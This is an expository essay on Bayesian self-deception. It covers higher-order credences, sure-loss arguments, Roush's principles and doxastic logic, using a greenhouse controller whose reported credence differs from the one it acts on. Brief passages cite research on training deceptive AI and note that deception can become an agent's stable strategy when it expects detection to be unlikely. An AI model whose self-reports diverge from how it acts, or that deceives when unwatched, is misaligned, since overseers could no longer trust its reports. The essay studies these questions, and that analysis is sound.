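# Can a Bayesian agent deceive itself? Beliefs about one's own beliefs, and the beliefs one acts on

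## What it would mean for a Bayesian agent to deceive itself

A Bayesian agent holds its beliefs as probabilities, revises them by a fixed rule when evidence comes in, and uses them to weigh the possible outcomes of its actions when choosing what to do. Philosophers and economists use it as a model of ideal reasoning, and engineers use it as a design for machines that must act under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes self-deception in people as, at a minimum, keeping a false belief against the evidence because of some wish or emotion, perhaps while behaving in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. It adds that philosophers dispute nearly everything beyond that. Although self-deception seems out of place in a Bayesian agent, an agent that has a model of itself also has beliefs about its own beliefs, and these can be wrong like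 any others.

### Credence, updating and action

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the axioms of probability. Take a computer that controls the roof of a greenhouse. Each morning its credence in rain by evening is 0.5. It has a barometer, and by its records the pressure falls on 64 percent of the days that turn wet and on 16 percent of the days that stay dry. This morning the pressure falls. Bayes' rule sets the new credence to the share of all falls in pressure that belongs to wet days:

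P(rain | fall) = P(fall | rain) × P(rain) / P(fall) = (0.64 × 0.5) / (0.64 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5) = 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.8

If the pressure had held steady, the same calculation would have given 0.18 / 0.60, or 0.3. This step, in which the agent adopts its old credence conditional on what it has just learned, is called conditioning.

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 that a belief is a disposition to act. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, adopts his view that having a certain degree of belief in a proposition means being ready to act as if it were true, at a risk of gain and loss proportional to that degree. On this view, 0.8 is the controller's credence, and not just a number in a register, if the controller is ready to act on it in this way. Bets are a convenient illustration, but other actions count too. Someone who crosses a road risks her life on having looked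 in the right direction for the country she is in, even if she never states any odds.

Suppose that rain through an open roof does 100 euros of damage, and that closing the roof has a cost in lost ventilation. A controller that minimises its expected loss closes the roof whenever 100 times its credence in rain exceeds that cost in euros. With a credence of 0.8 it closes the roof at any cost below 80 euros, and with a credence of 0.3 only at costs below 30 euros. From one closure at a cost of 50 euros, an observer can infer only that the credence is above one half, but by watching the roof at many different costs, the observer could narrow the credence down to 0.8. A cruder version of this idea is already in use for AI systems. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' notion of "acceptance", on which a system believes a proposition if it acts as though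 it observed the proposition to be true and would act differently if it observed it to be false. The test is to change the inputs and see whether the behaviour changes. If it does not, an observer cannot tell from the behaviour whether the system believes the proposition.

Suppose the controller also has a self-model, a part of its beliefs that describes the controller itself. When an operator queries it, the self-model gives the controller's credence in rain as 0.3, but the controller closes the roof as if rain had probability 0.8. The acting credence is the one that explains what the agent does, here 0.8. The self-ascribed credence is the one that the agent's self-model attributes to it, here 0.3. A divergence is a difference between these two credences in the same proposition. It could have a mundane cause, such as an error in a log the self-model draws on, which wrongly lists this morning's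 pressure as steady.

Ramsey's view easily explains this. Roush points to experiments on implicit bias, in which people who would never assent to a racist claim still favour some job applications over others that differ only in the racial association of the name. If willingness to act is part of believing, these people are wrong about what they believe. Roush argues that such a mistake need not expose them to a sure loss at betting.

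### Three faults under one name

A wrong self-model is only one of the things people mean by self-deception. The mismatch between the controller's 0.8 and its reported 0.3 is not evidence about the weather, and 0.8 may be an excellent estimate. The mismatch harms anyone who relies on the reported 0.3, including the controller itself if it plans around predictions of its own actions.

A false but self-endorsed belief is a different fault. Here, a belief is self-endorsed if it meets the agent's own standards and the agent's updating gives no reason to change it, whether or not it is true. If the barometer sits next to a ventilation fan and none of the controller's hypotheses allows for the fan's effect on the reading, the controller will be confident of rain on dry days. This can happen even if its acting credence and self-ascribed credence match exactly and every update follows Bayes' rule.

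An agent can also hold a belief because it is rewarded for holding it. Suppose the engineers who tune the controller reward low credences in rain, since an open roof saves electricity. The resulting credence might be accurate, and the controller's self-model might describe it correctly, including its origin. But the credence is low because of the reward, and it would have been just as low on a wet day.

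Accounts of human self-deception tend to combine these faults. Alfred Mele proposed jointly sufficient conditions that include a false belief, a motivated bias in the treatment of data that causes the belief, and better evidence for the opposite. Critics such as Richard Holton objected that a person could meet these conditions knowingly. She might cheerfully admit that she ignores certain data because they threaten a belief she cherishes, and Holton would call her wilfully ignorant, not self-deceived. Mele later added the condition that the person wrongly regards her own reasoning as properly directed. Funkhouser's *Do the self-deceived get what they want?* (2005) goes further and argues that self-deceivers want to believe something but fail to, and end up with a false belief about what they believe. By that standard, only the controller with the divergence deceives itself. The other two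 faults still matter because they can do as much harm and need different repairs.

### The static and the dynamic paradox

The traditional model of self-deception is based on deception between two people, in which one person intentionally gets another to believe something while knowing or truly believing that it is false. If the same person is both deceiver and victim, two paradoxes follow. The static paradox concerns the resulting state of mind, since the self-deceiver must believe a proposition as victim and its negation as deceiver. The dynamic paradox concerns the process, since a trick works only on someone who does not see through it, and a person who carries out a plan to deceive herself knows the plan.

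A Bayesian agent's credences in rain and in no rain add up to 1, so an agent at 0.8 for rain is at 0.2 for dry weather and cannot be confident of both. The static paradox therefore seems impossible for such an agent. The acceptance definition has the same consequence for AI systems. The greenhouse controller's credences are still consistent, because 0.8 is its credence that it will rain, while 0.3 is part of a claim about the controller itself. Funkhouser and Jordi Fernández dissolve the paradox for people in the same way, by moving the error up a level. This also explains the tension in the behaviour of someone like Ellen, a student in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, who insists that she is doing well in biology but avoids every chance to see her marks. She insists on it because of what she believes about her own beliefs, and she avoids her marks because of what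 she actually believes about how she is doing.

Critics, including Mele, reply that this removes the deception, because if Ellen never believes that she is doing well, it is hard to see what she has been fooled about. The reply has some force against a theory of the ordinary concept of self-deception. It has less force when other people use the agent's reports, because the agent then has a false belief about its own credence, and its reports mislead the people who use them.

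Those who hold that self-deception is intentional usually answer the dynamic paradox by dividing the self, often over time. For example, an official who has broken the law destroys the records, plants a false diary and counts on forgetting that she did so. When investigators ask about the crime a year later, she consults the diary and sincerely concludes that she is innocent. She never holds contradictory beliefs at the same time. Opponents object that much self-deception happens too fast for this, as when a philosopher stays convinced that her article is excellent while reading the accurate criticisms in the rejection letter. That is a fair objection about human psychology, but it doesn't show that self-deception over time is impossible in principle, and a machine can lose a record much faster than a person can forget. Others, including Donald Davidson, divide the mind into parts at a single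 time and hide the intention of one part from the other.

### Belief in belief

*Belief in Belief*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences, discusses Carl Sagan's parable of a man who says there is a dragon in his garage. Visitors ask to see it, and he says it is invisible. They offer to listen for its breathing, and he says it is inaudible. They propose throwing flour into the air to show its outline, and he answers at once that flour passes through dragons. Sagan used the parable to illustrate hypotheses that are protected from every test, while Yudkowsky focuses on how quickly the man makes his excuses. To know in advance which results he will need to explain away, the man must have an accurate model of an ordinary, empty garage somewhere in his head, and that model governs his expectations.

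His self-ascribed credence in the dragon is close to 1, but his acting credence is close to 0, since he would let the visitors throw the flour if he really expected a dragon. If he had believed all along in a dragon that leaves no trace, he could have said so at the start. Each further property he adds makes the hypothesis more specific and so, by the probability axioms, no more probable.

The phrase "belief in belief" comes from Daniel Dennett, who meant something slightly different by it. In his version, it is often easier to believe that one ought to believe something than to believe it, and a person can mistake the first for the second. Yudkowsky thinks this is too tidy as psychology, because the dragon's owner need never think that belief would be good for him. He only has to flinch from admitting that he lacks it. The distinction is worth keeping because the two readings match two of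 the faults. Dennett's concerns the rewards of believing, and Yudkowsky's concerns the self-model, since the flinch protects the owner's picture of himself as a believer.

### The case for immunity

A Bayesian agent does not seem able to discount evidence because it is unwelcome. Bayes' rule uses only a prior credence and the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, so what the agent would like to be true does not affect the update. The controller may prefer a dry day, but it uses that preference only after the update, when it compares the expected results of an open and a closed roof.

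A second argument covers agents that update correctly but choose their evidence with an eye to the result. The proof takes two lines, where H is the hypothesis and E the evidence:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

= P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

The right-hand side is the agent's average future credence, with each possible value weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is. For the controller, the sum is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.5, which equals its credence at the start of the day. Yudkowsky named this result in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and philosophers call a close relative of it the Reflection principle. The result also holds for whole distributions. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) describes an analyst who is unsure of the chance of success in a repeated trial. Her belief over the possible values is a beta(2,2) distribution, which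 is symmetrical and peaks at one half. She considers two further trials and assigns probabilities of 3/10, 4/10 and 3/10 to getting zero, one and two successes. Each outcome would give her a different new distribution, and the average of the three, weighted by those probabilities, is her original distribution.

So an agent cannot expect to shift its credence in a direction it prefers by choosing which evidence to consult. Suppose the controller's credence in rain is 0.5, but it would prefer to think the day dry. It consults only a forecaster that it knows announces "dry" on every dry day and on 80 percent of wet ones. With probability 0.9 the forecaster will announce "dry", and the credence in rain will fall to about 0.44. With probability 0.1 it will announce rain, and the credence will rise to 1. The likely small fall and the unlikely large rise balance, so the expected credence stays at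 0.5.

Bernhard Salow's *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* makes the same point about human inquiry. Derek Parfit had suggested that someone who wants to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid those by atheists. Salow replies that such a reader expects one-sided books to contain impressive arguments for their side, and has already allowed for them. Only arguments better than she expected should move her towards belief, and she cannot expect in advance that they will be. The same is true of a juror who has heard only the prosecution. Salow accepts that cruder methods might work, such as printing the case for one side in a handsome font and the case against it in Comic Sans, but these exploit a flaw in how people weigh evidence that an ideal Bayesian does not have.

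### What the case takes for granted

The theorem constrains what an agent expects given its own beliefs, but it does not guarantee that those beliefs will be true. Even its protection against wishful planning depends on four assumptions.

The truth has to be among the agent's hypotheses. Suppose the fan beside the barometer makes the pressure fall on eight days in ten, whether or not the day is wet, and half of all days are wet. The controller starts each morning with a probability of 0.5 that the day will be wet. It ends at 0.8 on the eight days when the pressure falls and at 0.3 on the other two, so its average is 0.7, although it had calculated that the average would be 0.5. A hypothesis about the fan would let the controller correct this error, but it has none. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes a learner with the same problem, who acts with certainty that the true model is among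 those she is considering, even after surprises have forced her to abandon earlier sets of models. A missing hypothesis can determine what an agent does as well as what it believes. In *Epistemic Traps* (2026), if every hypothesis an agent has makes detection unlikely enough, deception is its only stable course of action.

Yudkowsky states his result for a fixed proposition, one whose truth must not depend on the agent's belief. Whether it rains is such a proposition, because the controller's credence doesn't affect the weather. But whether the seedlings survive the night can depend on the controller's credence, if it turns the heating down because it is confident they will survive.

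The agent must not mistake its own outputs for data. In the records of other greenhouses, closed roofs are associated with rain because growers look at the sky before they close them. If the controller closes its own roof to test the motor and then counts the closed roof as a sign of rain, it makes this mistake. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls the error self-delusion and traces it to conditioning on an action that the agent should have treated as an intervention, meaning that the action was set from outside and gives no information about its usual causes.

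To be safe from self-deception, a Bayesian agent must also have an exact model of itself. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, imagine an agent who will become certain of heads if a fair coin lands heads, and will stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Her expected credence in heads is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, though her present credence is 0.5. If the coin lands tails, she cannot infer this from being unsure, because she is also unsure whether she is unsure, since she gives equal odds to being at 0.5 and to being certain of heads. Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, considers agents whose evidence may fail to tell them what their evidence is. If they go on conditioning, they can design experiments guaranteed to raise their credence in a proposition as high as they like, whether or not it is true. Gallow calls this "deliberate self-delusion" and takes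 it as a reason for such agents to update by another rule. Forgetting can also let an agent deceive itself. Salow sets aside the case of someone who asks a friend to tell her in a year's time that she is popular, knowing that by then she will have forgotten the request. When the friend does so, she can condition correctly on the compliment without knowing that she asked for it.

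## Being wrong about one's own credences without being incoherent

The greenhouse controller closes its roof as if rain had probability 0.8, but its credence in rain is only 0.3 according to its self-model. This is certainly a mistake, and many philosophers have thought it is also irrational, because an agent that does not know its own credences will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. If they are right, a coherent agent cannot have this fault, so a test for coherence would be enough to rule it out.

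### Probabilities of probabilities

To settle this, the agent's probability function has to cover statements about that same function. The controller's credence in rain is 0.8 but could have been different, so the controller can be uncertain about it, as it can about any other fact. If P is its probability function, P(P(rain) = 0.3) is its credence that its credence in rain is 0.3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models of Higher-Order Probability* describes the usual construction, which assigns a probability function to each world in a set of possible worlds. The statement that the credence in rain is 0.3 is then true in exactly those worlds whose function gives rain a probability of 0.3.

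The controller's situation can be modelled with four worlds, in which the day is wet or dry and the controller's credence in rain is 0.8 or 0.3. Suppose that in the actual world the controller assigns probability 0.8 to the wet world where its credence is 0.3, 0.2 to the dry world where its credence is 0.3, and 0 to the other two. It then has a credence of 0.8 in rain but is certain that its credence is 0.3. These probabilities add up to 1 and break no axiom.

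Many founders of Bayesian theory distrusted second-order probabilities. One objection, which Leonard Savage discussed, was that they collapse into first-order ones, because an agent that gives equal odds to 0.9 and 0.7 might as well adopt 0.8. But the average omits what matters here, since two agents that both act on 0.8 can have very different beliefs about which probability they act on. Brian Skyrms replied to the objections in 1980. In *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities*, first published in 1986, Gaifman (2016) built a full theory in which the inner probability belongs to an expert with the most knowledge available, not to the agent itself.

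Betting can also reveal an agent's credences about its own credences. The agent first bets on how it will bet on rain, and then bets on rain. It could cheat by choosing the second bet to win the first, so Skyrms proposed making the stake on the second bet much larger.

### Self-Respect

The principle that David Christensen calls Self-Respect links the two levels:

P(q | P(q) = x) = x

Self-Respect states that an agent's credence in q, on the supposition that its credence in q is x, should be x. Skyrms calls a version of it Miller's principle, and it is also Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle applied to the present moment. Robert Koons thought a version of it virtually undeniable. An agent that violates it seems to keep a credence it disapproves of. But the probability axioms don't entail Self-Respect. The four-world controller obeys the axioms and still violates Self-Respect, because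 its credence in rain, given that its credence in rain is 0.3, is 0.8.

Adding Self-Respect makes the controller's state impossible. If it is certain that its credence in rain is 0.3, then supposing so changes nothing, and

P(rain) = P(rain | P(rain) = 0.3) = 0.3

which contradicts the 0.8 it acts on. So an agent that satisfies Self-Respect cannot be certain of a false statement about its own credence. In the other direction, an agent with perfect knowledge of its credences automatically satisfies the principle.

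If the agent is unsure, much less follows. Suppose the controller thinks its credence in rain is either 0.9 or 0.7, with equal probability. By Self-Respect and the law of total probability,

P(rain) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8

For a single proposition, then, the principle fixes only the average of the self-ascribed credences. This controller acts on exactly the right average while giving no probability at all to the true value, 0.8. If it does give the true value some probability short of 1, it needs at least one other candidate above 0.8 and one below, or the average will be off. (A footnote by Roush suggests that one other candidate would do, but the sum then comes out right only if the two candidates are equal.)

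A stronger version of the principle covers the agent's credences in everything at once. Suppose the controller has finitely many hypotheses about which probability function it has, and let T be the true one. This version requires the controller's credence in any statement, given T, to equal the credence that the function described by T assigns to that statement. Suppose the controller's credence in T is 0.5. T describes the controller's own function, so the principle requires its credence in T, given T, to be 0.5. But the probability of T given T is 1. The same contradiction arises for any credence in T strictly between 0 and 1, so the controller must either be certain of its true credences or give them probability zero.

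The second option is possible. Suppose one credence function gives rain a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.7, and each assigns probability 1 to being the controller's function. Let the controller's actual function be the even mixture of the two, which gives rain 0.8. This mixture satisfies the stronger principle, yet the controller is certain that it has one of the two original functions when it has neither. The principle does not allow an agent to think that its self-model is probably but not certainly right. This result would mean less with a continuum of candidate functions, because each could have probability zero without being ruled out.

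Adam Elga faced a similar problem when he asked how an agent should defer to an ideally rational agent that may doubt it is ideal. His solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* explains it, is to defer to the credences the ideal agent would have on the supposition that it is ideal. For the controller, this means comparing its credence in a statement given T with the credence that T's function assigns to the statement given T. When the statement is T, both credences are 1, so the contradiction disappears and the modest position is possible again.

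### Betting on one's own credence

Soshichi Uchii argued directly in 1973 that an agent must know its credences. Suppose the controller's credence in rain is 0.8, but it gives a probability of only 0.6 to the statement that its credence is 0.8. It then regards 60 euros as a fair price for a ticket that pays 100 euros if that statement is true. A bookmaker can buy the ticket from it for 60 euros and collect 100, so the controller loses 40 euros. If the controller is instead certain that its credence is 0.3, it will pay 100 euros for a ticket that pays 100 euros if its credence is 0.3, and lose the full 100 euros.

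These losses look sure because the argument covers only possibilities in which the controller's credence in rain is 0.8. Sure-loss arguments normally hold an agent's credences fixed because they are meant to show how the agent fares with the odds it has. Roush argues that this reason doesn't extend to bets about credences. The controller's credence in rain sets the odds for a bet on rain, so it should stay fixed when the controller makes that bet. But a bet on B is about that credence, and its odds are set by the controller's credence in B. Holding the credence in rain fixed as well assumes that the controller could not be ignorant of it, which is the point in dispute.

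Roush compares the case to a coin that has landed heads but is still covered. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.6 will lose if she bets against heads with a bookmaker who has looked. She loses because she doesn't know how the coin landed, not because she is incoherent.

The comparison is imperfect because the bookmaker has to look at the coin to be certain of winning, whereas with the controller he needs to know only which odds it accepts. Every sure-loss argument allows him that knowledge, so he needs no more information to profit from the controller's ignorance of itself than to exploit an agent that breaks the axioms.

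An agent that gives rain 0.8 and no rain 0.4 will pay 120 euros for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay 100, and it could discover the loss by adding up the prices. The controller, by contrast, couldn't discover its loss by any arithmetic on the ticket for B. It would have to find out something about itself, for instance by recording the costs at which it closes the roof. Roush's reply therefore succeeds in defending the controller's coherence, since coherence concerns how credences fit together and not whether they are true, but the controller can still lose money. An agent that assigns probability zero to the credence it actually has is in the worst position, because conditioning on its own losses can never raise that probability.

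### No Gratuitous Interference

A second, indirect argument is meant to show that an agent that violates Self-Respect faces a sure loss. If it succeeded, certainty about one's credences would have to be accurate after all. The argument uses a conditional ticket, whose price the bookmaker refunds if the condition is false. Suppose the controller gives a probability of 0.4 to the statement that its credence in rain is 0.3, and conditional on that statement gives rain a probability of 0.8, where Self-Respect requires 0.3. It will then pay 80 euros for a ticket that pays 100 euros if it rains, conditional on its credence being 0.3. It will also pay 10 euros for a ticket that pays 25 euros if its credence is 0.3. If its credence really is 0.3, it will sell an ordinary ticket that pays 100 euros if it rains for 30 euros.

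| Gain or loss in euros | Credence is 0.3, rain | Credence is 0.3, dry | Credence is not 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional ticket on rain, bought for 80 | +20 | −80 | 0 |
| Ticket on its own credence, bought for 10 | +15 | +15 | −10 |
| Ordinary ticket on rain, sold for 30 | −70 | +30 | no sale |
| Total | −35 | −35 | −10 |

The controller loses in every column. The conditional ticket removes the possibilities that let the controller escape the direct argument. Roush replies that the table mixes odds the controller actually has with odds it might have. The figures 0.8 and 0.4 describe its actual dispositions but do not imply that its credence in rain is 0.3. It would accept the price of 30 euros only if that were its credence.

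She then proposes a principle to replace Self-Respect, called No Gratuitous Interference:

P(H | P(H) = x) = P(H)

with the proviso that P assigns no value to any other statement of probability, or set of such statements, that is probabilistically relevant to H, whether alone or together with P(H) = x. The thought behind it is that having a certain credence is not in itself a reason to have that credence. An agent that follows the principle treats the bare fact that it has a particular credence in rain as irrelevant to whether it will rain.

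The principle blocks the sure loss because the agent follows it whatever its credence turns out to be. If the controller's credence in rain is 0.8, its conditional credence is 0.8 too. If its credence is 0.3, its conditional credence is also 0.3, so it would pay only 30 euros for the conditional ticket. In the first two columns it would then buy and sell rain at the same price, and those bets would cancel out. The totals become +15, +15 and −10, which is the fair bet on its own credence at a probability of 0.4. Changing the stakes doesn't help the bookmaker, because within each possibility the bets on rain are at a single price and so cannot lose in both wet and dry weather. A guaranteed loss would therefore require the bet on the credence to lose whether or not the credence is 0.3, which is impossible.

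A defender of Self-Respect can object that Roush lets the conditional odds vary between possibilities here, but held a bet's odds fixed when she answered the direct argument. If the conditional price stays at 80 euros in every possibility, the 35-euro loss returns. But the controller that acts on 0.8 would never sell a bet on rain for 30 euros, so it cannot incur that loss. This fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's conclusion that some sure-loss arguments support Self-Respect as an ideal, but the strongest kind does not.

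Under the new principle, the controller can be certain that its credence is 0.3 and still act coherently on a credence of 0.8. This follows from the axioms alone, because conditioning on something the agent is certain of changes none of its credences. It was Self-Respect that turned a false belief about a credence into a contradiction. Agents can still follow Self-Respect, within the same proviso, if all their certainties about their own credences are true. Roush treats it as a special case of her principle.

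The proviso limits when No Gratuitous Interference applies. A controller that has compared its past forecasts with the weather has beliefs about how reliable its credences are. These beliefs make its having a particular credence relevant to whether it will rain, so the principle no longer applies. An agent can therefore follow the principle without treating its own judgement as worthless, but the principle does not apply to most agents that keep records of themselves.

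### Implicit bias and the value of doubt

Roush's main example of a divergence in people is implicit bias. Suppose someone on a hiring committee sincerely denies that women are, as such, less competent, but regularly prefers men to equally qualified women. Her self-ascribed credence in the generalisation is 0, while her acting credence is higher. Nothing suggests that her belief changed between denying the claim and choosing candidates. Her disposition may have been the same throughout, though it took several decisions to reveal it.

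She may instead simply like working with men, which would be a preference rather than a belief about competence. Or she may have what Tamar Gendler calls an "alief", an automatic, belief-like response that clashes with what a person says she believes. Roush sees no inconsistency in also counting an alief as a credence, though she notes that some aliefs are incoherent when described this way. For example, someone who has watched two glasses being filled with sugar and water may be reluctant to drink from the one she herself has labelled "sodium cyanide", even though she would bet as much on that glass being safe as on the other. She then has two sets of odds on the same proposition, and Roush thinks it fair to call such an alief irrational.

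If the biased committee member counts as coherent, she can use decision theory to manage her own possible bias. Roush compares someone who is certain she is unbiased, and sees no need for precautions, with someone who is unsure and takes precautions such as removing names from applications. Roush assumes that the generalisation about women is false and that the precautions work perfectly but use some resources. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff from the hiring decision and the second is the payoff from being right or wrong about oneself. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters to her argument.

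| | Certain of being unbiased | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Actually unbiased | 3, 1 | 2, −1 |
| Actually biased | −2, −1 | 2, 1 |

The certain person does best if she is right and worst if she is wrong. The unsure person gives up some of the best outcome, but she chooses good candidates either way. So doubt is better for someone who wants above all to avoid the worst case, provided that the precautions are not too burdensome.

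If we take the numbers at face value, we can also work out when doubt is better on average. Let b be the probability that she is biased. The expected total is 4 − 7b if she is certain and 1 + 2b if she doubts, so doubt is better when b is above one third. If only the hiring decision counts, the threshold drops to one fifth. Someone who is certain that she is unbiased sets b at zero and finds no reason to doubt, so an outsider with evidence about people like her can make this calculation better.

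The advantage comes from the precautions, which a person who knew for certain that she was biased would also take. Doubt about oneself is therefore better than false certainty but no better than knowledge. Roush allows that being certain of a falsehood about one's own beliefs may never help.

### Second-guessing

An agent that has evidence about its own reliability needs a rule for using that evidence. Roush, in *Second Guessing*, considers a witness who is 95 percent confident that John is the murderer because she saw the crime. She then learns that psychologists have found confident eyewitnesses to be overconfident. Under Self-Respect without a proviso, she should stay at 0.95 whatever she learns about her reliability. Roush thinks this confuses two claims. The fact that the witness has a credence of 0.95 is not by itself a reason to change it, but it can be a reason when combined with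 evidence about how often such credences are right.

Her rule rests on the Principal Principle, under which an agent's credence in q, given that the objective chance of q is z, should be z. If the agent believes that its credence in q is n, and that the chance of q when it has that credence is z, then its credence in q should become z. For example, if the controller's records show rain on 60 percent of the mornings when its credence in rain was 0.8, the controller should lower its credence from 0.8 to 0.6. By the same rule, an agent that learns it has been underconfident should raise its credence. The agent treats its own credence as it would treat another person's, like the reading of an instrument with a known error.

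The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the slightest uncertainty is enough to let an agent coherently believe that its credence is far from the chance. This is true if the agent only has to obey the probability axioms, but there is a limit if its conditional credences already follow Roush's rule. A controller whose credence in rain is 0.8 can then give a credence of at most 0.5 to the hypothesis that its credence in rain is 0.8 and the chance of rain at that credence is 0.6. If it gave the hypothesis more than that, its total credence in rain would fall below 0.8, even if it were certain of rain on every other hypothesis. An agent that follows the rule therefore cannot keep its old credence once it is nearly sure that the credence is miscalibrated.

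The agent could fall into pathological self-doubt by asking how reliable its corrected credence is, then questioning the next correction, and so on without end. Roush answers that each round needs its own evidence. To revise the 0.6, the controller would need a record of mornings on which it began at 0.8 and then corrected to 0.6. Each further round has fewer relevant cases to draw on, and the agent should stop when it runs out of evidence, which Roush suspects often happens after the first round.

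Self-correction is risky when the credence an agent believes it has differs from the one it acts on, because the rule uses the believed credence. Suppose the controller's self-model puts its credence in rain at 0.3, but it acts on a credence of 0.8. Its records show rain on 35 percent of mornings when its credence really was 0.3. If the controller follows the rule, it will move its acting credence from 0.8 to 0.35. If 0.8 was a good estimate, the controller has made it worse by applying a sensible rule to a false belief about itself. So the controller needs to check what its credence is before correcting it.

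### Evidence about one's own credences

Philosophers disagree about how an agent could check its beliefs about its own credences. Dogramaci (2016), in *Knowing Our Degrees of Belief*, describes the traditional Bayesian view that people have no special access to their own credences and must infer them as they infer other people's. On Roush's account, people can still learn a great deal about themselves from their behaviour, because they spend far more time with themselves than with anyone else. Dogramaci doubts that behaviour is enough to determine what a person's credences are. The theorems that derive credences from choices yield a unique set of credences only if those credences are assumed to obey the probability axioms, and critics ask why that assumption should be true of a given person. The inference from the controller's roof to a credence of 0.8 depends on the same assumption.

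Dogramaci prefers the view that people can introspect their credences. He doesn't mean that they sense the strength of a feeling, since Frank Ramsey had already observed that people often feel nothing about what they are surest of. One theory he considers is that the brain happens to contain a mechanism that detects its own states. Whether this mechanism also detects degrees of belief would depend on how it is built. The controller's log is such a mechanism, and an agent that has to rely on one can receive false evidence about itself.

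Kauss (2024), in *A Rational Agent With Our Evidence*, argues that an agent can be fully rational and still lack evidence about some of its own credences. The argument starts from a scenario of Timothy Williamson's in which our evidence makes it very probable that nobody is confident of some obscure logical truth. A perfectly rational agent with the same evidence would make no logical mistakes, so it would be confident of that truth. If it knew this about itself, it could not also believe that nobody is confident of it. Williamson assumes that it would know. Kauss replies that our evidence does not reveal this agent's credences, so an agent with only our evidence would not know them either. It should follow the evidence and believe both that the statement is true and that nobody is confident of it. Kauss holds that the demand to respect one's evidence overrides the demand to be coherent when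 the two conflict in this way, so an agent with such limited evidence can be incoherent without being irrational.

Roush defends self-ignorance by arguing that an agent can be wrong about its credences without being incoherent, whereas Kauss argues that an agent can be incoherent without being irrational when it lacks evidence about itself. The two claims are compatible if Kauss means more by coherence than obeying the probability axioms, since the pair of beliefs in the scenario breaks no axiom.

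Both positions allow a rational agent to be confident that it will rain and also confident that it is not confident of rain. Sentences that express such a state sound absurd in the first person and are called Moorean sentences, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. Roush accepts that probabilistic coherence, like logical consistency, does not explain what is wrong with them. Ruling out such states requires a further rule, such as the introspection axioms of many logics of belief, which require an agent to believe that it believes whatever it believes.

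## Beliefs about beliefs in logic and in belief revision

The introspection axioms come from the logic of belief, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka founded in 1962. This logic represents whether an agent believes a statement, but not how strongly. Logicians write Bp for "the agent believes p" and BBp for "the agent believes that it believes p". With this notation, they can prove which mistakes about oneself each axiom rules out, and work out what happens to an agent's beliefs about itself when it learns something new.

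### From credence to belief

The simplest link between credence and belief is the Lockean thesis, according to which an agent believes p when its credence in p is above some threshold. Michael Titelbaum, in his chapter of *The Open Handbook of Formal Epistemology* (2019), edited by Pettigrew and Weisberg, notes that the threshold is usually below 1 but well above one half. With a threshold of 0.7, the greenhouse controller believes that it will rain when its credence in rain is 0.8, but not when its credence is 0.3.

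The main objection to the thesis is the lottery paradox. Suppose an agent knows that exactly one of 100 tickets will win a fair lottery. It has a credence of 0.99 that any given ticket will lose, so it believes this of every ticket, yet it also believes that one of them will win. These beliefs cannot all be true, even though the agent's credences are coherent. Hintikka's logic assumes that an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs together, and an agent with a threshold below 1 does not satisfy this assumption. One way to satisfy it is to count only certainties as beliefs.

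Hintikka represented beliefs with possible worlds. A world v is accessible from a world w if v is compatible with what the agent believes at w, and the agent believes p at w if p is true in every world accessible from w. Each of the main axioms then corresponds to a condition on which worlds are accessible from which, as Caie explains in *Doxastic Logic*.

| Axiom | In symbols | Condition on the worlds |
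|---|---|---|
| Consistency | If Bp, then not B(not-p) | Every world sees at least one world |
| Positive introspection | If Bp, then BBp | If w sees v and v sees u, then w sees u |
| Negative introspection | If not Bp, then B(not Bp) | If w sees v and w sees u, then v sees u |

None of these axioms requires the agent's beliefs about the weather to be true. Logicians usually assume all three for an ideal agent, but Caie thinks it a mistake to ask which set of axioms is right, because different idealisations are useful for different purposes. He also warns against turning a description of an ideal agent into a rule for real ones. An ideal agent would plausibly believe that it is ideal, but a rational agent that isn't ideal shouldn't be required to believe that it is.

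### Moore's sentence

Moore's sentence is "p, but I do not believe p". It can easily be true, since there are many truths that any given agent does not believe. Hintikka showed that a consistent agent with positive introspection still cannot believe it. Suppose that it does:

1. B(p and not Bp), by assumption.
2. Bp, and also B(not Bp), because each half of the sentence follows from the whole.
3. BBp, from Bp by positive introspection.

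The agent now believes both that it believes p and that it does not, so its beliefs are inconsistent. The argument also works for an agent with a threshold above one half, since it cannot give both a statement and its negation a credence above one half.

The result fails without positive introspection. The controller acts on a credence of 0.8 in rain but is certain that its credence is 0.3. It is coherent, but with a belief threshold of 0.7 it believes "it will rain, but I do not believe that it will rain".

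A second version of the sentence is "p, but I believe that not-p". An agent that believes this believes p, so by positive introspection it believes that it believes p. It also believes the second half of the sentence, that it believes not-p. These two beliefs about its beliefs conflict only if the agent also believes that it is consistent. Hintikka's agents believe every law of their own logic, so they believe that they are consistent if consistency is one of those laws.

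### Peculiar, unstable and conceited reasoners

In the 1980s the logician Raymond Smullyan classified reasoners by how their beliefs relate to the facts and to each other. An accurate reasoner believes only truths. A conceited reasoner believes itself to be accurate, so for every proposition p it believes "if I believe p, then p is true". A peculiar reasoner believes some p and also believes that it does not believe p. An unstable reasoner believes that it believes some p but does not believe p.

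The controller with an acting credence of 0.8 and a self-ascribed credence of 0.3 is peculiar. The man with the dragon in his garage is unstable, since he believes that he believes in the dragon but doesn't expect to find one. Both have false beliefs about their own beliefs, so both are inaccurate, but neither has to be inconsistent.

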